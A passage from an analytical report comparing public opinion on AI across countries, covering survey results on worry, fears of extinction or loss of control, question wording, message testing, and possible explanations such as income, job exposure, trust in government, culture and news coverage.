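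Young people are worried about AI despite being familiar with it. Among workers in the Ipsos survey, 68% of Gen Z said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 46% of baby boomers. GlobeScan suggests that questions about jobs and who benefits from AI feel more personal to people who are just starting work, and mentions that graduating students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at their ceremony. GlobeScan's survey offers only limited support for this explanation, because young Italians also face a competitive job market and very few of them called the dangers of AI very serious.

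### Countries that don't fit their region

Gallup, Ipsos and Pew broadly agree on which regions are more worried about AI. Folha de S.Paulo summarises Gallup's results as showing more worry in the economically stronger countries of the West and more acceptance in Asia. Ipsos finds Latin America and Asia relatively optimistic, and Europe and North America relatively nervous.

"The West" is a poor label for the countries most worried about AI, especially in Europe. In Pew's 2025 figures, Germany (29%), Sweden (31%) and Hungary (33%) were all below the median for concern, and about as worried as Kenya and Indonesia. The most worried rich countries were mostly English-speaking or in southern Europe. Even Britain, at 39%, was much closer to Argentina and Spain than to the United States. Wealth alone is unlikely to explain American worry, because Germany and Sweden are also rich and their publics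 are less worried.

Brazil is a middle-income Latin American country where people have heard relatively little about AI, yet in Pew's surveys they are as worried as people in the United States. Worry in Argentina (39%) and Mexico (35%) was also above Pew's median in 2025. Latin America therefore looks optimistic mainly in the Ipsos survey, whose samples in Brazil and several other countries over-represent better-connected people.

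Singapore is an exception in the other direction, an Asian country whose people seem worried about AI even though they expect to benefit from it. ISCA lists it with China, Indonesia and Thailand as a place where people are relatively optimistic about what AI will do for their jobs and the economy. Yet 58% of Singaporeans reported anxiety about AI, eight points above the Ipsos average, and 30% of young Singaporeans called its dangers very serious, the same share as in Britain. More than half of Singaporeans have heard a lot about AI.

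The Philippines is a more extreme exception. Among the countries in Bautista and colleagues' data, it had the highest share of people worried that AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, at about 82%, compared with 43% in Finland. Filipinos were also the least comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery, so their unease extends beyond work.

South Korea is the most puzzling case. It is rich, yet in Pew's 2025 survey it had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI. South Koreans were also among the most comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery. But 76% of them expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, which АПН reports as the highest share in Pew's 2026 survey, tied with Australia. Only the Australians, however, say they are more concerned than excited, while 61% of South Koreans say they are "equally concerned and excited". Either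 South Koreans see enough benefits to make up for the lost jobs, or many of them prefer the middle answer to a question about their feelings.

### Places and dates the surveys leave out

These results come from a selective set of countries. None of Pew's 2025 survey, GlobeScan's survey and the latest International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) release covers Russia, Central Asia or any low-income country. In sub-Saharan Africa, they cover only Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, leaving out Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which have more than 100 million people each. The ISSP release includes no Latin American countries. GlobeScan surveyed people in Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia only online, and mainland China also appears only in online surveys.

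Pew has begun to fill the gaps by adding countries such as Ghana, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and Gallup's project should fill many more once it has results from all of its roughly 140 countries. Until then, any statement about what "the world" thinks of AI is mostly about rich countries and the larger middle-income ones. The Bangladeshi result suggests that the poorest countries may differ from these. If they resemble Bangladesh, the typical response there will be mixed feelings or no answer, rather than worry or excitement.

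Most of these figures predate the warnings that reached governments in September 2026, so they can't show any effect of those warnings. Ipsos finished its interviews in April 2026 and Pew in June, while GlobeScan's figures are from the summer of 2025 and some of the social survey's go back to late 2022. Lowy's November figure, which covers only Australia, is up one point since March. If Lowy interviewed people after the warnings, this suggests that the warnings changed few Australians' minds, at least on whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits.

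## How many people fear loss of control or extinction

Between about a quarter and nearly three quarters of Americans tell pollsters they expect or fear that AI will end humanity, depending on the question's wording. In most other countries, nobody has asked this question, and the large international surveys measure feelings about AI in general.

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a public database of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, illustrates how thin the evidence is. Its compilers grouped many of the questions by subject. One group on extinction has three questions, all from a single country, and another has five questions from two countries. A broader group on extinction or other catastrophes covers 10 countries, as does a group on loss of control and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). These four groups contain 33 questions in total, compared with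 285 in the groups on general feelings about AI and on its risks and benefits, each of which covers 37 countries.

Average agreement was 49% for the questions on extinction or catastrophe and 62% for those on loss of control. These two broader groups have only 12 or 13 questions each for their 10 countries, so most of those countries probably contributed a single result, and one result can't show whether fear is growing. In the two small extinction groups, average agreement was 54% and 28%, a gap that probably reflects differences in the questions more than differences between the countries.

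### Public First's survey of 15 countries

Public First, a London polling firm, ran one of the widest recent surveys to touch on loss of control, polling more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report the results in *AI becomes a top global concern*. Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Loss of human control was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. GZERO Media (2026) published these results in June, before the warnings of that September.

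A third is far above Gallup's result in the United States, where fewer than 0.5% of people named technology as the country's most important problem. But Public First asked about the next five years and let people name several concerns. It presumably also gave them a list that included AI, since few people would come up with "geopolitical rivalries" by themselves.

The survey ranks countries by the balance of opinion on whether AI will make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, says that Public First has asked every year since 2024 whether AI will make things better or worse for respondents themselves, for society and for the next generation.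 None of these questions mentions control or extinction. A Nigerian could expect AI to improve society and still fear it taking over, so the ranking can't show which of the 15 countries is most afraid of catastrophe. It also doesn't include China or any low-income countries.

### Six American results

The United States has enough polls on extinction to compare them. The British polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". A SmarterArticles blog post, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), reports that YouGov also polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine.

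Two more polls came after the September warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a national poll released on 30 September.

| Date of poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
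| October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| October 2025 | Likely that AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| May to June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Each pollster in this table asked a different question, so the results don't show a trend. The share who thought AI likely to destroy humanity did not really halve between October 2025 and June 2026 and then more than double by September. "Destroy humanity" can mean ruining what is good about human life, while "go extinct" is harder to interpret loosely. Quinnipiac's question, whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, is the easiest to agree with, because hardly anyone can rule that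 out.

How concerned people are about extinction also differs from how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 2% may reasonably be very concerned, while someone who thinks extinction is likely in the very long run may not be concerned at all. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about half of Americans said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within the next thousand years.

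Some answers are hard to take literally. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but surely far fewer live as though they expect that. Perhaps some took "could" to mean only that it is possible, and others chose the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI or distrust the people who make it.

Fear for human survival also covers more than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% figure therefore overstates how many Americans mainly fear losing control of AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many of those who chose human misuse must worry about both.

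### How catastrophic fear differs from general unease

Some people fear an AI catastrophe but still have a favorable opinion of AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 34% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, and 73% were concerned about human survival. Those shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of Americans must hold both views, and the true figure is probably much higher. Many of the people who build AI systems hold roughly the same two views.

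The two worries may also be strongest among different people. Pew found that people who had heard a lot about AI were often more excited about it than others. But in 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Both groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the gap isn't simply due to frequent users being more anxious in general. Non-users may have known too little about AI to have an opinion, or early users may have read more of the warnings. Far more people use AI now, so the gap may have changed.

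### Why prompting raises the numbers

A prompted question names the danger and asks for a reaction, while an unprompted one, such as "What worries you about AI?", leaves people to think of the danger themselves. As expected, prompted questions produce higher figures.

Nearly everyone who would bring up extinction unprompted would also express concern if asked about it, but many people who express concern when asked would never bring it up. To do so, they must have thought of it before, remember it during the interview and consider it more worth mentioning than anything else. The translator in Manila would talk about her income if asked what worried her about AI, but if then asked whether AI might threaten humanity, she could honestly reply that she was somewhat concerned. The unprompted share is therefore roughly the prompted share multiplied by the chance that a worried person brings it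 up. If 60% of people are worried and one in 20 of them would bring it up, the unprompted share is 3%.

A poll question can also create a worry that wasn't there before. "Somewhat concerned" is a natural answer when a pollster asks about human extinction, especially for someone with only a few seconds to think, so the "very concerned" share is probably a better guide to settled fear. That share was 19% in YouGov's American poll of April 2023 and 38% in Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026, though the easier wording of Quinnipiac's question explains some of the difference. In Britain, 75% told YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, but only 29% were very concerned.

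People seem more likely to express concern about human extinction when a poll names AI. In 2026, YouGov asked Americans about the possibility that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. When it asked about AI by name later that year, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Some of the gap may be due to the months between the polls, and liberals and Democrats are not quite the same group. But it is also easier to worry about a particular danger than about a category that includes it.

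Asking people to choose from a list falls between the two methods, because it prompts them to think of AI but also of other threats. In 2016, 5% of Britons picked robots or artificial intelligence when they could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. By 2023, the figure had risen by 10 points in little more than a year, according to YouGov (2023), but it was still far smaller than the share the direct question found in 2025. Americans saw a similar list in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and 55% picked nuclear war and 34% climate change.

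People raise other worries in more open conversations. When YouGov interviewed people in the UK in 2026, 32% mentioned misuse of AI and online harms, such as scams and deepfakes, and 26% mentioned ethics, fairness and social effects.

Specialists' answers also depend on the wording. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their biggest worry, and only about 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction.

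Prompted figures show how many people would accept the idea if a politician or newspaper put it to them, while unprompted figures show how many are already thinking about it. The two can differ widely. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, while 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI, only about 2% did both. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 18 of all other voters. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make hardly any difference to whether people treat AI as a political issue.

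### Which warnings people find compelling

Many people accept that AI could be catastrophic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking about catastrophe mobilises them, and concluded that it is the worst way to do so.

In one survey, 1,063 Americans compared messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each theme had three messages. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last.

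The respondents came from five online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers set quotas and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The sample therefore resembles the American electorate on those measures, but it isn't random and includes nobody from other countries. Nigerians or Brazilians might rank the themes differently.

Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. The others are from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see those warnings fail. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a survey of five countries that June, and the test confirmed its strategy.

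The method measures only relative appeal. Every question requires one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" choice, so existential risk would still have come last if all six themes had moved people to act but it had moved slightly fewer than the others. The researchers also did not observe whether people signed petitions or wrote to legislators. Three messages per theme are very few to judge it by. A single message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and one or two badly written messages could have done the same to existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, but their results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

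They offer three psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These reasons are plausible, but they come from other research, and the message test doesn't show which of them apply. Internet search behaviour provides some support. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the publicity in 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

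The same researchers surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. When asked directly, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern about loss of control is also around 60% in various polls, including theirs. So people say they are about as worried about losing control of AI as about the subjects that did best in the message test, but they apparently lack a reason to do anything about it.

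### The case for talking about catastrophe anyway

Even if campaigners accept all of this, they have good reasons to talk about extinction. The most important is that the response should fit the risk. Voters who worry about their children's chatbots will demand age limits and better safeguards, which would do little to stop a developer from training a system that it can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will create demand for broader measures, but nobody has shown that this happens. Their favoured theme, jobs, also has a weakness. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

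Messages about AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the test does not show that people dismiss catastrophic risks in general. Nuclear war is an even clearer example of a catastrophic risk that people have taken seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, affected both opinion and policy, but they argue that it worked because people remembered Hiroshima and the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive as AI systems cause more real incidents. The test took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026 and used unattributed messages, so its results may not apply to warnings from well-known insiders.

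After those warnings, about half of Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI leaders who talk about the technology killing humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought it was marketing. Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48% to 31%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen calling on the country to "pump the brakes" until it has rules in place. The poll is weak evidence that talk of extinction mobilises people, since answering a poll takes little effort, but it suggests that such talk hasn't alienated them.

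### What moved after September 2026

YouGov polled in both Britain and the United States that month. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, reported that worry had grown, but it is harder to say how much of the growth involved extinction. On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That wording is clearer than December's question about a possible threat to humanity, so the two results can't be used to measure a change. Later in the autumn, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that worries centred on privacy and trust, and that half of Britons still used AI every week.

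Americans' concern about AI ending humanity now differs by political leaning. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The warnings can't explain the whole rise, because YouGov had already found growing concern during 2025.

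Other polls from September show the same divide. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. President Trump has dismissed such fears, which may have kept some of his supporters from adopting them.

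Opinions of AI in general hardly moved. After the warnings, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, two points fewer than in March and well within the margin of error. This is the best before-and-after comparison available, and it matches the Lowy Institute's figures for Australia. Perhaps Americans judge AI's usefulness in daily life separately from the risk that it might kill them.

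## Why people in richer countries worry more

Concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries, as Lippert reports, but the strength of the link with income depends on the survey question. Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, compared Ipsos results with income per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country with an income per person below about $36,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. The most cautious countries, including the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands, were all richer than that.

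Pew's question about feelings shows a much weaker link between national income and concern. In the earlier table of 17 countries, the average share of people who are mainly concerned is 37% in the 11 rich countries and 31% in the six middle-income ones. The differences among rich countries are far larger, ranging from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. Leaving out Brazil would widen the gap between the two groups to 10 points, so a few countries can make the link look strong or weak.

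People can also be less keen on AI without being more afraid of it. In the Asia-Pacific countries that Ipsos (2026) surveyed, 64% of people said AI products made them excited and 52% said nervous. In Europe the figures were 39% and 50%, so on this question at least, the difference to explain is mostly Europeans' lower enthusiasm. North Americans were both the most nervous, at 65%, and the least excited, at 29%.

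Economics Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that those in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's effect on the economy. The study offers three possible reasons, all hard to test. Workers in richer countries know more about information technology, so they also know more about its dangers. More of them do the kind of service work that AI can now automate. And people in poorer countries may hope to "leapfrog", using AI to modernise their industries and make up for skill shortages. Other researchers point to trust and culture.

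The 31 countries also provide less evidence than 31 independent cases would. Sweden and Denmark, for example, are both rich, but they also have similar languages, welfare systems and labour laws, so if Swedes and Danes feel the same way about AI, the two countries hardly count as separate evidence that income matters.

### Exposure to AI

People in richer countries have heard more about AI, so more of them can worry about it. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, used this difference in awareness to explain why people in richer countries expect more job losses. According to The News International, she said that people who are more aware of AI are more likely to believe it will eliminate jobs.

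People in richer countries may worry more partly because they have heard more about AI and so are more likely to have an opinion about it. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to expect job losses, largely because others are more often unsure. If people who were unsure learn more about AI and come to expect job losses, the national share who expect them rises, even if nobody who already had an opinion has become more pessimistic.

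This can't be the whole explanation. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more, so those who expected a change were almost evenly split. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that the unsure share fell only from 16% to 14% between 2024 and 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points. If the unsure are excluded, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from about 76% to 83%. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so something else has probably made them more pessimistic.

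Exposure explains general concern even less well. Countries' awareness correlates only weakly with their concern (0.36), so it accounts for only about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in concern between countries. Japan and Germany are among the clearest exceptions.

Using AI may affect worry more than hearing about it does, but surveys disagree about where people use it most. Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025) describes a United Nations Development Programme survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. In countries with low or medium human development (a measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy), about 14% had used AI for health, education or work in the past month. In the next group up, which includes China, about 24% had. People in the richest countries used AI more but may have trusted it less, which would fit the idea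 that exposure to AI makes people worry more.

An online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, found the opposite pattern of use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. However, the Nigerian sample was unusually urban and educated, and data on whole populations show AI use rising with income, so the UN survey is probably more accurate about national populations.

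### Aware countries and aware people

The exposure explanation seems to conflict with the Pew Research Center's finding that, within many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than others to be excited about it. But countries with greater awareness can still be more concerned. Suppose, for example, that a richer and a poorer country have 100 people each.

| | Richer country | Poorer country |
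|---|---|---|
| Have heard a lot about AI | 60 | 20 |
| – of whom mainly concerned | 24 (40%) | 4 (20%) |
| Have heard little or nothing | 40 | 80 |
| – of whom mainly concerned | 20 (50%) | 24 (30%) |
| Mainly concerned in total | 44 | 28 |

In each country, people who have heard a lot are 10 points less likely to be concerned than everyone else. But concern is 16 points higher in the country with more of these people.

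Greater awareness of AI does not explain why the richer country is more concerned, though the totals alone might suggest it does. Suppose the poorer country caught up, so that 60 of its people had heard a lot, and the newly informed answered like those who were already informed. Then 12 of the 60 and 12 of the other 40 would be concerned, or 24 in total. Concern would fall by four points, moving further from the richer country's level. Something else must therefore make people in the richer country more concerned, however much they have heard.

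Treating a fact about groups as a fact about the individuals in them is called the ecological fallacy. Pooling all 200 people regardless of where they live doesn't help either. Of those who had heard a lot, 35% would be concerned, compared with 37% of the rest, so awareness would appear to make almost no difference.

Awareness could still raise concern in a way that comparing individuals would not show. In a country where AI is constantly in the news, even people who say they have heard little may have seen the most alarming headlines. Everyone would then be more concerned than in a country where AI rarely comes up, and the totals would look like those in the table.

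The conflict also disappears when pollsters ask about jobs, because more aware people are more pessimistic about them, and so are people in more aware countries. An educated Indonesian may be more likely than her neighbours to expect job losses but less likely to be mainly concerned about AI, perhaps because she expects other people to lose their jobs or thinks the benefits are worth it.

### Jobs at risk and hopes of catching up

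Earlier automation mostly replaced manual work, while today's AI systems write, translate, program and answer customers' questions. Richer countries employ a larger share of their people in such work, so they have more to lose. People in poorer countries may instead see AI as a way to get richer. GZERO Media reports that in Public First's survey, optimism often went with hopes that AI would drive economic growth and widen access to opportunities.

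Pew's 2026 results fit this explanation fairly well. In both Australia and South Korea, 76% of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years, as did 71% in the United States. These were the three highest figures in the survey. The median across 37 countries was 46%, and TechSpot reports that the share was much lower in poorer countries. People in richer countries were also generally more worried that AI would widen economic inequality.

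Age differences provide some further support. The News International reports that adults under 35 were more likely than older people to fear job losses in countries with very different incomes: Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia. General concern is usually higher among older people, so younger adults may fear job losses more because they are thinking about their own working lives.

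Experimental evidence also suggests that AI's effect on jobs shapes people's views of it. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that presented different scenarios for AI in the workplace. Demand for strict rules was highest when companies cut jobs without making extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. The scenarios shifted opinion across the political spectrum, including among radical-right voters. However, this doesn't show that Australians worry more than Nigerians because they do different kinds of jobs.

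Hopes of catching up are harder to measure, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer some indirect evidence. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical plans for regulating AI. The plans varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, who would regulate, and at what level. Overall, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose plans that put safety first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

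Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth driven by technology. China is a difficult example, though, because it is much richer than India and has a large AI industry to protect. Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while only 7% thought it would narrow it.

S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of adult internet users in India felt that AI could take their job, compared with about half in the United States and China. India would be among the least worried countries if a country's mix of jobs explained worry. One likely reason for the higher figure is that many Indian internet users work in software and call centres. Fear of AI may depend quite closely on a person's own job but only loosely on their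 country's average income.

The Philippines, which also has a large call-centre industry, doesn't fit either. Most Filipinos in the International Social Survey Programme were worried that AI would take over many jobs. Yet when Pew asked in 2026 whether there would be fewer jobs, more Filipinos were unsure than said yes. The two results are compatible, since people can worry about something without knowing whether it will happen.

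Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's occupations and whether they thought AI needed regulation. This also counts against the idea that fear for office jobs drives opinion, because office workers should then want more regulation than builders do. The evidence is only indirect, because wanting regulation isn't the same as being worried, and a builder may worry about his daughter's job in a bank.

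South Korea is the hardest country to fit to this explanation, because many people there expect job losses but few are mainly concerned about AI. S&P Global found that about two-thirds of its adult internet users thought AI could take their own job. Yet Sacchi and Buzzelli found that support for an independent authority to oversee AI was around 60% in South Korea and Italy, the lowest of the 11 countries, compared with over 80% in Britain.

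Perhaps South Koreans expect fewer jobs but don't dread losing them. The country's workforce is shrinking as the population ages, so automation would not necessarily cause unemployment, and South Korean companies make many of the memory chips that AI systems need. The wording of the questions may matter too. Stanford HAI reports that in another survey, more than 60% of South Koreans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, the opposite of Pew's result. The chart beside that passage shows answers to a different question, so the figure may be an editing mistake. If the figure is correct, South Koreans' expectations about jobs are too sensitive to wording to explain much.

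### Trust in governments and companies

People who expect their government to keep AI under control can enjoy its benefits and leave the risks to officials. According to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the share was 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. These differences match the contrast between worried Americans and optimistic Southeast Asians.

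However, worry about AI could instead be causing distrust of government. Americans who are already worried may distrust their government because they think it is doing too little about AI. In a survey of all 50 states, 41% expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, and 27% expected it to go too far. People may also overstate their trust where criticising the government is risky.

The survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found a similar divide in trust in AI. On average, 53% of employees trusted AI at work, but the share was between 40% and 48% in most of Europe and North America, and much higher in India, China and Nigeria. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, so the young, educated online samples don't fully explain them. The adjustment doesn't account for the views of people who were never online, however. Trust was also high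 in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are both rich.

People can trust an AI tool without trusting the company that sells it. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed research mostly from North America and Europe and found low to middling trust in technology companies to regulate themselves. This may help explain worry in those regions, but the review offers little evidence about poorer countries, where trust in companies could be just as low.

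Pew also asks people whether they trust foreign powers to regulate AI, and their answers seem to have little to do with AI. In 2025, a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. In 2026, the medians across seven middle-income countries were 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The two surveys covered different sets of countries, so they don't show that trust in China rose. Fagan connected the 2026 result to views of China, which have become more favourable in many middle-income countries. Very few people in Bangladesh or Sri Lanka are likely to have compared Chinese and European AI law. If people judge their own governments in the same way, Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI may mostly reflect what they think of that government in general.

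Lundgren and Tallberg provide the most direct evidence against the trust explanation. They found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies was significantly related to whether people thought AI needed regulation, although people who saw AI as very risky were more likely to think so. Two effects may cancel out, since people who distrust their government may be more afraid of AI but also doubt that officials would regulate it well. The study didn't test whether trust makes people less worried, so its results weaken the trust explanation but don't refute it.

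Singapore is the best evidence that trust in government may make people less worried about AI, because the other explanations predict that its rich and well-informed people would be pessimistic. Economics Observatory cites a Microsoft estimate that over 60% of people there use AI, compared with around 35% in Britain and under 30% in Denmark. The economy also depends heavily on finance and other office work. Yet Singaporeans are strongly optimistic about AI. Their very high trust in their government is a plausible reason, though evidence from one country isn't enough to prove it.

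Even in Singapore, trust doesn't seem to remove worry, since a majority also report anxiety about AI. The same seems true in Indonesia. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 34% of Indonesians said they felt cautious about AI's growing role in everyday life, the highest share of the 17 markets, compared with 27% of Singaporeans and 22% overall. If trust worked mainly by reassuring people, Indonesians should not be the most likely to feel cautious, although "cautious" is a mild word and someone can be careful with a technology while trusting the government to regulate it.

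### Culture and discomfort with uncertainty

Cultures differ in how comfortable people are with unfamiliar and unpredictable situations, and AI is both. A society that prefers clear rules and tested methods might therefore dislike AI more than one that is used to improvising. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who considered AI's effects unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. This makes the idea plausible for individuals, but it may not explain differences between countries.

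Discomfort with uncertainty is a poor guide to which countries worry most about AI. The best-known measure of this trait is the uncertainty avoidance index created by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. Greece has the highest score and is among the countries most concerned about AI, but Japan and South Korea also score high and are less concerned than most. The United States, Australia and Canada are among the most worried countries, yet they score below average. Singapore scores close to the bottom, which fits its people's optimism about AI but not their anxiety.

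Other aspects of culture may matter more, but researchers have rarely tested them. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and concluded that cultural attitudes to risk and trust in institutions shape how people see it. But only about a tenth of the studies compared countries, and 28% were about the United States. Even if a study of Americans alone finds that those with certain values dislike AI, it can't show that those values are why Americans dislike it more than Koreans do.

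Culture also changes too slowly to explain some of the recent shifts in opinion about AI. The share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, the largest increase in any country surveyed. In Germany, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025. Culture might still explain why some countries stay more worried than others over many years, but pollsters have not been asking about AI for long enough to find out.

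The strongest evidence of a cultural pattern is that worry is so common in rich English-speaking countries. Economics Observatory notes that these countries follow the United States closely in Pew's results and that other analyses have found the same. Language alone can't explain this, because Nigeria and Singapore also use English widely. But Americans, Australians, Canadians and Britons read many of the same stories about AI, often from the same news organisations, so the pattern may partly reflect shared news coverage rather than shared culture.

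## How news coverage spreads or filters warnings about AI

Newspapers wrote about AI for years before most of their readers had used it. *Global News Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence* (Ittefaq, Zain and colleagues, 2025) analysed 38,787 articles published by newspapers in 12 countries between 2010 and 2023. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) lists that study among several that found a sharp increase in coverage. It adds that such studies have mostly mapped topics and tone, and have rarely examined what the press tells people about risks.

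A country's press can cover AI heavily and still pass on few warnings. Newsrooms can present AI as a business opportunity, a race between countries, a source of near-term harm or a possible catastrophe, and only the last conveys the fear of losing control of it.

Bárbara Mota used software to sort 6,829 articles from 12 major newspapers by topic and tone, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026). The articles dated from 2010 to 2024, and half the newspapers were in the global North and half in the global South (roughly, richer and poorer countries). Coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold within two years of ChatGPT's launch, mostly because of debates about disinformation, elections and regulation. Newspapers in the South were more hopeful about AI, especially as a way to develop faster and depend less on foreign technology.

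### How two warnings reached African readers

Warnings about catastrophic AI risk usually come from laboratories or researchers in North America or Britain, and are first published in English. A warning typically reaches a reader in Accra only if an international news agency or broadcaster reports it and a local editor then picks it from that day's agency stories. In much of the world, someone also has to translate it.

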